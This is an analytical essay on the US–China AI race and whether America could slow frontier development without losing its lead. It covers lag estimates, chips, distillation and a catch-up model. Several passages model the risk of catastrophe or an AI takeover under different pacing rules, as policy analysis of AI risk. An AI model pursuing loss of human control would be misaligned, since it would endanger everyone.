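Talk of an AI race could produce one through what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which one country takes a step to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. Left alone, Beijing might have been content to follow America at a distance and concentrate on putting AI to use. But if Washington declares that the winner takes everything, drops its safety rules and cuts off China's access to chips, Chinese leaders may well decide that coming second is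 too dangerous. In a related argument in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo warns that treating AI as winner-takes-all raises the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

Abiri applies this reasoning to regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. The belief makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, if rules slow development enough to matter, and if being first adds more to a country's safety than hasty deployment takes away. If governments on both sides act on it, each drops its safeguards out of fear of the other, and the result is what he calls mutually assured deregulation.

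Abiri disputes the claims that racing ahead would give America a lasting lead and make it more secure. He points out that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one, on a website where users vote between models' answers, fell from about 9% to 2% in the thirteen months to February 2025, although America had roughly ten times the compute. He also argues that rivals soon get the same dangerous capabilities by copying or theft, so a country that rushes ahead without safeguards helps to arm its enemies. He has in mind capabilities ranging from cyberattacks and disinformation today, through biological weapons, to AI that nobody can control.

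This is a good case against the idea that a country can win first and regulate later, provided that leads stay short and undramatic. Abiri himself says that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. People who expect recursive self-improvement believe it would, and measurements from 2024 can't refute them, because AI was doing little AI research then. An article in Lawfare objects that the AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge about AI leaks quickly, but a sudden acceleration of research might create a finish line and let the leader advance faster than its knowledge leaks.

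Abiri's figures are also a problem for Amodei, because if the American lead nearly disappears within a year or so, democracies can give up very little of it for safety. Abiri defends regulation rather than a halt, so even if he is right on every point, it doesn't follow that America could stop for two years and keep its lead.

Rendall and colleagues update the argument and identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence: America might lose, the race might provoke a war, or both countries might cut corners until nobody controlled the result. They doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that many officials still regard as science fiction, but they think an attack would become more likely if one country's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Amodei says that self-improvement has begun across the industry, so that condition may be less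 remote than it once was.

They doubt that a race to superintelligence is under way. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and China isn't publicly talking or acting as if it means to get there first. American sales of advanced chips to China suggest that Washington isn't consistently racing either. But they warn that Beijing may feel compelled to join a race if America insists there is one.

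It is hard to know how much weight to give this. A government racing in secret would also look calm in public, although it would probably not let its companies give away their best models. Alibaba's chief executive has named AGI as his company's main goal, according to a report that Amadori and colleagues cite, so at least some Chinese developers want to build it, whatever the state intends. Even if Americans started the talk of a race, dropping it now might not undo its effects. If Chinese leaders have already committed money and prestige to catching up, they could see a change of tone in Washington as a trick or a sign of weakness.

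The most practical suggestion from Rendall and colleagues is to share methods for aligning a superintelligence, which makes sense whether or not China is racing. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a country that learns how to align one has good reason to tell the others. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been a disaster for Americans too. But a method that makes a model do what its developers want can also make it more useful to them, so some of what America shared would help China compete.

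## How far behind China is, and how much it relies on American work

Amodei wants the democracies to slow down by no more than their lead over China, which requires measuring that lead. In late 2022 some experts put America at least three years ahead. In July 2026, after Moonshot AI and Alibaba released new models, the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", according to Chow (2026) in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. By late November people were talking of a nine-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow that he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on".

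### Estimates of the lag

The most careful estimate of the gap in months comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined by then, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

The method, which comes from school exams, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises towards one as ability grows. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The lag is the time between American models reaching a given ability and Chinese models reaching it. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.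 GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task.

DeepSeek had published results that put V4 level with American models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes down to the choice of tests, as some of CAISI's scores show:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
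| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, unpublished tasks) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimate) |

V4 came close to Opus 4.6 on the well-known public tests and beat it in mathematics, but fell far behind on the other three tests. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. V4 may also be better at exam questions than at long practical tasks. CAISI works for a government that wants to be ahead, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

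Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, caused more alarm in Washington, because the company compared it to the best models that American firms were selling. A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers gave each model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measured how far it got towards a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, which allows any code to be run on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 achieved it in none.

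The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 averaged 17 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, averaged 11 steps.

The joint assessment covered only hacking and did not give China's lag in months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations interpreted it as showing a lag of about six months, and put China six to eight months behind overall (CFR, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). China may still be gaining ground in hacking. Earlier in July, the British institute AISI published tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two open-weight models most likely to be in the lead. It found that the gap in hacking between open and closed models had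 shrunk during 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index. It found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so that gap is a fair guide to China's position too.

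Other common estimates give the gap between the best American and Chinese models as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% and called that the lowest on record. Stanford's earlier figure was lower, so the two must measure different things.

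Chinese models have since slipped in the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. K3 was third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). By early December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth, with 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65, the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) wrote in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months.

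### Why the estimates differ

A gap in test scores is hard to convert into months of lag. On the mathematics test in CAISI's comparison, V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5, which had a perfect score. On PortBench the gap was 34 points. An average over easy tests can therefore make the models look nearly equal, and adding harder tests widens the measured gap even if no model has changed.

The Kimi model dropped to twelfth in late October, when Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions to its index. Qi Ruifeng notes that the same model had ranked fourth under the old version. He thinks the new version is fairer, because what matters now is whether a model can work on its own for a long time. Because the index changed, the drop is not evidence that China slipped in the autumn. K3's fall between July and September is better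 evidence, since it came before the change, as American companies released new models.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, because companies release models in bursts. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that K3 came out seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Claude Fable 5. If K3 had matched those models, China would be a few weeks behind. But K3 scored 158 on Epoch's index and Fable 5 scored 163, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a five-point gap amounts to about four months.

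Converting points to months this way only works while the frontier moves at a steady speed. In early 2026 the average gap between open and closed models was eight points. At 14 points a year, that would be seven months, but Epoch measured four, which suggests that the frontier had recently been moving much faster than usual. When the frontier speeds up, the gap in months can shrink even if the gap in ability stays the same.

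All these figures compare released models. Laboratories use new models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) mentions that OpenAI cancelled a release in September over safety concerns. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, America's lead is longer than these figures indicate.

Hard practical tests of software engineering and hacking are the most relevant to a decision about a halt, because software engineering speeds up AI research and hacking is one of the abilities governments fear most. Evidence from 2026 suggests that China is six to nine months behind on these tests. The lag is about four months on Epoch's broader index. The claim that China is only a few weeks behind rests mostly on release dates and public benchmarks, and is probably wrong.

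### Chips

The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in models. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, estimates that America has about nine times as much compute as China, close to the tenfold advantage that Alexander assumed in 2025. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, presumably because American chips are spread over more large companies. The ratio also depends on which companies one compares. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined, but those firms are small compared with Alibaba.

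Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, scored close to GPT-5 and Grok 4 with a small fraction of their training computation. On Epoch AI's index, K2 Thinking scored 145, Grok 4 scored 147 and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch estimates that training K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-5 took about 16 times as many and Grok 4 more than 100 times as many, though Epoch calls both American figures speculative. Moonshot may be extremely efficient, or it may have learned from models that other companies had paid to train.

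China cannot yet make up the shortage with its own chips. The controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of the country, so Huawei and other Chinese chip designers depend on factories with older equipment. In the Institute for Progress projections that Alexander cited, smuggling at its usual rate cuts America's advantage in new compute from 31-fold to tenfold. If both figures are right, about two-thirds of China's new compute would come from smuggled chips, and the rest from chips it made or bought legally. The projections predate the approval of H200 sales, which should increase the legal share.

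Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad. According to CFR, the White House said in July that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Renting let Chinese companies use Nvidia's chips without importing them, until a US Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences and aims to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

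Asian data centres soon began looking for American customers to replace their Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The fall may have had other causes, but Chinese demand was probably a noticeable part of the market.

People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, and expects to take a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. By that estimate, Moonshot gets about half its speed from foreign data centres. McGuire adds that K3 is too large to run on an ordinary computer, so its users need advanced chips in the cloud, almost all of them made by American firms. He concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology.

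### Home-grown and borrowed capability

On the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capability into two parts. The home-grown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The part that comes from America consists of:

- smuggled compute
- distillation of American models
- training environments (practice tasks for AI models) bought from American suppliers
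- espionage, and staff who return to China from America
- the help that Chinese developers get from using American models in their own work

An American halt would cut into the borrowed part only.

China does substantial AI work of its own. It publishes 41% of the world's top AI papers, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Qi Ruifeng credits DeepSeek with original technical work and says American companies have since adopted Chinese methods for making models more efficient.

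Distillation is the part with the most published numbers, though they come from an interested party. Anthropic has accused operators linked to four Chinese companies, all of which compete with it, of collecting at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP breaks the total down as follows:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
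| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

Alibaba's exchanges all took place within about six weeks between April and June 2026. When Anthropic released a new Claude, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

These counts are a poor measure of how much the companies gained. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges, but in April it had the best Chinese model that CAISI had tested. It may have needed less help, or used other American models or accounts that Anthropic never noticed. The timing also makes the gains hard to judge. On Epoch's index, China came closest to the American frontier in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was about three points behind. That was more than a year before the Alibaba campaign, and by November 2025 the gap had grown back to about nine points.

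Distillation is widespread in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies encouraged distillation in a manufacturing policy, but didn't tell anyone to distill American models. Distillation is legal, and companies commonly use it on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic object to rivals distilling theirs without permission.

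People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP, which wants the government to protect America's lead, concedes that benchmark scores cannot show how much progress is home-grown and how much comes from distillation. K3 often identifies itself as Claude, which McGuire takes as a sign of copying, but a model could also learn to do this from Claude's answers on the open web.

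Even by McGuire's account, distillation replaces only part of the training process, and the rest still takes a lot of chips. Distillation also leaves developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned about this in a 2024 paper describing how they had used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to improve one of Alibaba's models.

Estimates of the other American contributions are largely guesswork. A successful theft may never be discovered, and nobody can measure the knowledge that an engineer brings back from California. Parrack warns that America's lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing a model's weights or the secrets behind its training. Citing a 2024 RAND study, he says that the laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state. His warning is about what China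 could do, so it is little evidence of how much of China's present ability comes from spying.

### What the crackdown has changed

OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distill during 2026, and the first effects appeared in the autumn. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. The company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule on overseas data centres could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The safeguards and the rule are also delaying DeepSeek's flagship model, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

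This is reasonable evidence that losing access to American models and chips slows Chinese developers, but weak evidence of how much. It comes largely from anonymous sources and covers only a few weeks. The rule on data centres arrived while the safeguards were still taking effect, so their impacts are hard to separate. If the delays at Z.AI were typical and set the best Chinese developers back two months, a lag of seven months would become nine, the figure in Ahmed's warning.

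Z.AI also released a different model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If that is true, the shortage has pushed Z.AI towards better engineering, as earlier export controls are often said to have done for DeepSeek. Chinese companies also keep the answers they have already collected.

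The crackdown will help show how much of China's progress came from distillation. If distillation was the main reason, as Washington claims, the gap should widen over the next year as long as the safeguards hold. If it was one of several, Chinese developers should recover after a few late releases. The new chip limits will make the result harder to interpret, because they would widen the gap in either case.

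### Other countries

If American laboratories stopped, no country except China could soon continue near the present frontier. Britain has the talent, and Epoch lists Google DeepMind's models as both British and American. But DeepMind belongs to Google, so an American law could cut off its money and chips. France has Mistral, whose Medium 3 model scored about 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025, roughly eight months after American models reached that level. That lag is not much longer than China's usual one, but the score is uncertain. Mistral also has far less money than the American laboratories. American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion in private investment, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report.

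The Gulf states have capital and energy, and Malaysia and Thailand already host advanced chips, but none of them has a leading AI developer. They also depend on American chips, so Washington could refuse to supply any country that took up the work. If Washington halted American laboratories but kept selling chips, it might instead help other countries take up the work. Chips that American developers no longer wanted would become cheaper for everyone else, and some of the researchers and investors would probably move abroad.

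## What happens to the gap when the leader slows down

Every estimate of China's lag comes from a period when American companies were developing AI about as fast as they could. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important question for a decision about slowing down is how large the gap would be if America did slow down. Nobody can measure that in advance, so people have modeled it. The models are simple and most of their inputs are guesses, but they show which guesses matter.

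### Why a six-month lag might last a year

Suppose American developers stop while China is six months behind. Chinese developers would catch up in six months if they progressed as fast as the Americans had. But they have kept up partly by learning from American models. A laboratory gains a lot by training its model on the answers of a much better one, and very little once the two are nearly equal. So Chinese developers would have to rely more on their own research as they caught up.

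Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into an equation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1. If it halts at 0, a follower six months behind starts at −0.0585 and progresses like this:

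dF_B/dt = a · e^(γt) · 10^(F_B) + δ · (F − F_B)

- F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's, so the left-hand side is the follower's progress per month.
- t is the number of months since the halt.
- a, about 0.0016, is the speed of the follower's own research at the date of the halt, if its models were already at 0.
- γ is the growth rate of the follower's research capacity, which doubles every year. Compute doubles every six months, but Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research.
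- 10^(F_B) is the boost that research gets from better models. It grows tenfold between 0 and 1.
- δ, about 0.106, is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader.

The first term is the follower's own research. The second is diffusion, which stops when the follower draws level. At the start, diffusion contributes 0.106 × 0.0585, or about 0.0062 a month, and own research about 0.0014. Diffusion therefore supplies roughly 81% of the follower's progress. Solving the equation gives the rest of the path:

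| Months since the halt | Gap | Progress from diffusion, per month | Progress from own research, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.0062 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.0041 | 0.0018 |
| 6 | 0.023 | 0.0024 | 0.0022 |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.0011 | 0.0027 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.0032 |

After six months the follower has closed only about 60% of the gap, and it takes another six to close the rest. If its research stayed at a constant speed r, the catch-up time would be (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/r), where G is the gap at the halt, or about 16 months with the starting values. Growing compute and better models shorten this to 12 months.

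The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took both it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and chose a and δ to produce them. The 81% follows from those two numbers and is sensitive to them. In a simpler version where own research doesn't speed up, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lag is four months, and 58% if it is eight.

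### How much depends on China's own research

Gan also keeps the lag at six months and lets the follower do more of its own research. If diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress, the follower catches up in 9.1 months. At 41% it needs 7.6 months, and with no diffusion it needs exactly six. A follower without diffusion that has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. This is less than the lag because the leader had only half as much compute when it made the same progress six months earlier.

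China is presumably somewhere in between, but the main example assumes that its own research is surprisingly slow. Gan's follower does its own research at 13% of the leader's speed, as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's compute. By Parrack's estimate, a leading Chinese laboratory has more than a quarter as much compute as its American counterpart. If four times the compute doubles the speed, that laboratory's own research should run at a little over half the leader's speed. With that speed in the equation and the lag still at six months, the follower catches up in about seven months. With the national compute ratio of nine to one, it takes a little over eight.

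Seven or eight months seems a better guess than twelve, though compute isn't the only factor. Chinese developers might get less out of their chips than Americans do, and they may lose access to the chips that are smuggled or rented abroad. But China publishes a large share of the world's best AI papers, which suggests it could make significant progress alone.

This affects Amodei's proposal that democracies slow down by no more than their lead. If diffusion is as important as Gan assumes, that limit is too strict. America could stop for about twice as long before China drew level, so a six-month lead would allow about one year of the extra year or two of safety research that Amodei hopes for. If China does most of its own research, the limit is about right, and the same lead would allow well under a year unless something else slowed China down.

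### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down can stay ahead much longer than one that stops. In the version of the model where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed r and the leader moves at speed v, the gap settles at (v − r)/δ. The follower eventually overtakes the leader if v is less than r, but otherwise never does, however much it borrows.

At full speed, Gan's leader spends half its compute on research. It could cut research to about 0.86% of its compute and still keep the lead, but at 0.5% the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. These percentages are very low because the follower is weak. With Parrack's laboratory ratio of 3.5, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 50% divided by 3.5, or about 14%. That would still be a big slowdown, since it is less than a third of the leader's normal research compute.

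A leader near the minimum has hardly any margin for error. At a research share of 0.85%, the leader takes 47 months instead of 18 to reach the top of the scale, and the follower catches up just as the leader gets there. If American intelligence had underestimated Chinese progress, it would probably be too late to speed up.

The AI Futures Project wants America to stop first anyway, at least for a while. Lifland (2026) sets out the group's preferred course in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. America would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, America would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Whether this plan is reckless depends a lot on whether the talks could fail within seven months or twelve.

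### When slowing down raises the risk

A rule that makes the leader safer can increase the overall danger if the follower keeps racing. Gan estimates the chance that either country causes a catastrophic failure or loses control of AI. Gan takes more assumptions from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which supposes, as an example, that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

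| What the leader does while the follower races | Catastrophe risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Risk if both countries carry on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Does research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps the monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

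The last two rules raise the risk in the middle column. Without a follower, they would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 68% and 65%. But both slow the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most capable. The follower then has time to catch up at the most dangerous stage, with less knowledge of how to keep its systems safe. Its share of the worldwide risk rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 36 with the older-models rule and 47 with the ceiling. Fixed limits on research compute work better because they spread the delay over the whole period.

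The AI Futures Project had recommended slowing down late, because time is more valuable when AI is smart enough to help with alignment. It conceded that spending longer at lower capability levels might be better if rivals can easily steal or distill the leader's models. Gan's follower gets most of its progress from the leader, so this exception applies. The group has since grown more doubtful about one kind of late slowdown. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against waiting to halt development until a company can't show that its next model is safe, because by then it may be too late to slow down. And if a company's security is poor, others can steal its algorithms and do harm with them even if the company never builds a dangerous model itself.

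Gan's warning about the two rules depends on a big assumption, that the first country to reach the top of the scale ends the danger from both, perhaps by stopping the other's programme. Under that assumption, a leader gains by finishing quickly. In the right-hand column, where both carry on, the ceiling makes no difference and the older-models rule helps slightly. The 12-month pause hardly helps there either, because the follower still goes through its own dangerous period. Making the follower safer helps much more. If it learned about safety as fast as the leader, the risk after the pause would be 62% instead of 94%. If it kept its own slow safety programme but adopted half of what the leader learned, the risk would be 47%.

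The percentages depend heavily on the assumed takeoff speed and are not forecasts. If the leader needed 36 months at full speed, the best time to start a 12-month pause would be nearly 15 months in rather than at the beginning. Under the more favourable assumption, the pause would then leave a risk of 49% instead of 29%.

### The argument from compute

Parrack is less worried about losing a few months' lead in models. Parrack thinks America's lead of several years in compute is more important, and that America could slow down without giving it up. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean limiting the compute that laboratories use for research while they continue to sell access to their models, so the argument doesn't cover a halt.

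With 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, a leading American laboratory can run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so 3.5 times the compute doesn't give 3.5 times the speed. Parrack puts the advantage at about 1.9 times when both laboratories have equally capable models. Gan assumes that four times the compute doubles the speed, which implies a similar advantage of 1.87 times, the square root of 3.5. This may well be the right order of magnitude, but two people making a similar assumption isn't independent evidence for it.

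America could use some of its lead to work on safety and security, and rely on compute to avoid falling behind. If the American and Chinese laboratories were equally capable, the American one could match the other's research speed with 29% of its own research compute. If it used twice as much compute as the Chinese laboratory, it would progress about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43% of its research compute left for other things.

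If American and Chinese models were equally good, America's larger supply of compute would let it run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If China put half its compute into research and America matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much left to run AI (8.5 units to China's 0.5). Parrack thinks this would let America field several AI defenders for every AI attacker.

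These ratios are rough. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the national ratio at about seven. If the laboratory ratio were lower in the same proportion, it would be 2.7, and American research would be about 1.6 times as fast. The argument still holds at those figures. A bigger problem is that having more chips in use doesn't always mean getting more useful work done. DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on most of CAISI's benchmarks, and a hacker may need to get past a defender only once.

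Gan and Parrack also both assume that American compute would keep growing during a slowdown. Much of the money for that growth comes from investors who expect better models. Gan acknowledges that pacing could change investors' incentives, but leaves this out of the model. Laboratories that kept selling their existing models would still have some revenue, so pacing threatens funding less than a halt would. A long slowdown could still leave America with fewer chips than either of them assumes.

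Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow a company down overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of those setbacks. That is plausible for a mild slowdown, but a company would have to avoid a great many setbacks to make up for a slowdown of a year or two.

### What Anthropic's delay costs

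In a passage reposted by StanislavKrym, Amodei described delaying Anthropic's next pretraining run by at least six weeks as "very substantial". It may be a substantial commercial sacrifice, with American rivals so close behind. But Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

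The number is so small because much of the six weeks is not lost. Anthropic is delaying one pretraining run while its research continues. Its staff can still run experiments, improve the later stages of training and use today's models to write code. When the run starts in January, they can use what they have learned in the meantime, and the new model may be better than the one they would have started in November.

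Other proposals to restrict pretraining have the same weakness. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He pointed out that such a limit misses progress made outside pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but consider other methods better.

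Anthropic's other commitment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research, should matter more if the company keeps it up. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

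Each new model has its own waiting period, so the total delay can exceed a single wait. But it doesn't grow very large, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. So a company that waits 14 days per generation loses much less than 14 days of research each time.

All these numbers suggest that mild rules wouldn't buy much time, but they also weaken the objection about China. A delay of a few days, or even a month, won't lose the race. Even the longer waiting period would use up only part of a six-month lead by the time AI research was fully automated, and China would also slow down somewhat because it would have less American progress to copy. By the later milestone, though, a 90-day wait could use up most of the lead if China didn't slow down at all.

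Counting days of delay leaves out some of what Anthropic is doing. A reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that, besides the work planned for those six weeks, the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could make the next model safer without much delay. But Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead.

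### What would change the answers

Parrack raises three possible problems for the argument from compute. China might pool its compute while America can't, export controls might fail during the slowdown, or America might accidentally lose its lead and fall behind China.

Pooling compute could remove most of America's advantage in research speed. Suppose, for illustration, that a leading Chinese laboratory has a third of the country's AI compute. If Beijing gave it the rest, its supply would triple, and the leading American laboratory would have only about 1.2 times as much. American research would then be 8% faster than Chinese research, instead of 90% faster. Taking those chips away from other companies and their customers would be expensive, but a government that believed the race was nearly over might do it. America would still have far more compute in total, but to use that advantage in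 research, its laboratories would have to pool their chips too, which would be hard to arrange among competitors.

Failed export controls could do even more damage. Suppose direct sales of advanced chips cut the ratio of American to Chinese compute to two, as in the projections for new compute that Scott Alexander cited. If laboratories kept their present shares of each country's compute, the leading American laboratory would have about a fifth less than its Chinese counterpart, and would be slower even without a slowdown. This would take time because America would keep the chips it already has, but total compute grows so fast that new chips soon outnumber old ones.

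Anthropic has described a similar scenario for 2028, in which Washington leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies quickly catch up. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), think the most likely course lies between strictly enforcing export controls and bargaining them away. A slowdown that relies on America's compute advantage would be much safer if Washington also wrote the controls into law.

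Whether chip controls help more than measures against distillation and theft again depends on how much research China does for itself. In Gan's main example, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. But if the catch-up time is really about seven months because China does most of its own research, then by Gan's formulas a 10% cut in that research would add about 0.6 months, compared with about 0.1 months for a 10% cut in diffusion.

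Losing the lead would matter less if America could easily win it back. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader halts for 36 months and the follower passes it, but the leader restarts with all the compute it has accumulated and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The leader wins because the follower, once in front, has nobody to learn from and does its own research very slowly. If the follower's research ran at a little over half the leader's speed, as Parrack's laboratory ratio suggests, it would reach the top after about 27 months under the same equation, while the leader was still halted. So a temporary loss of the lead is tolerable only if China's own research is slow or the halt is fairly short.

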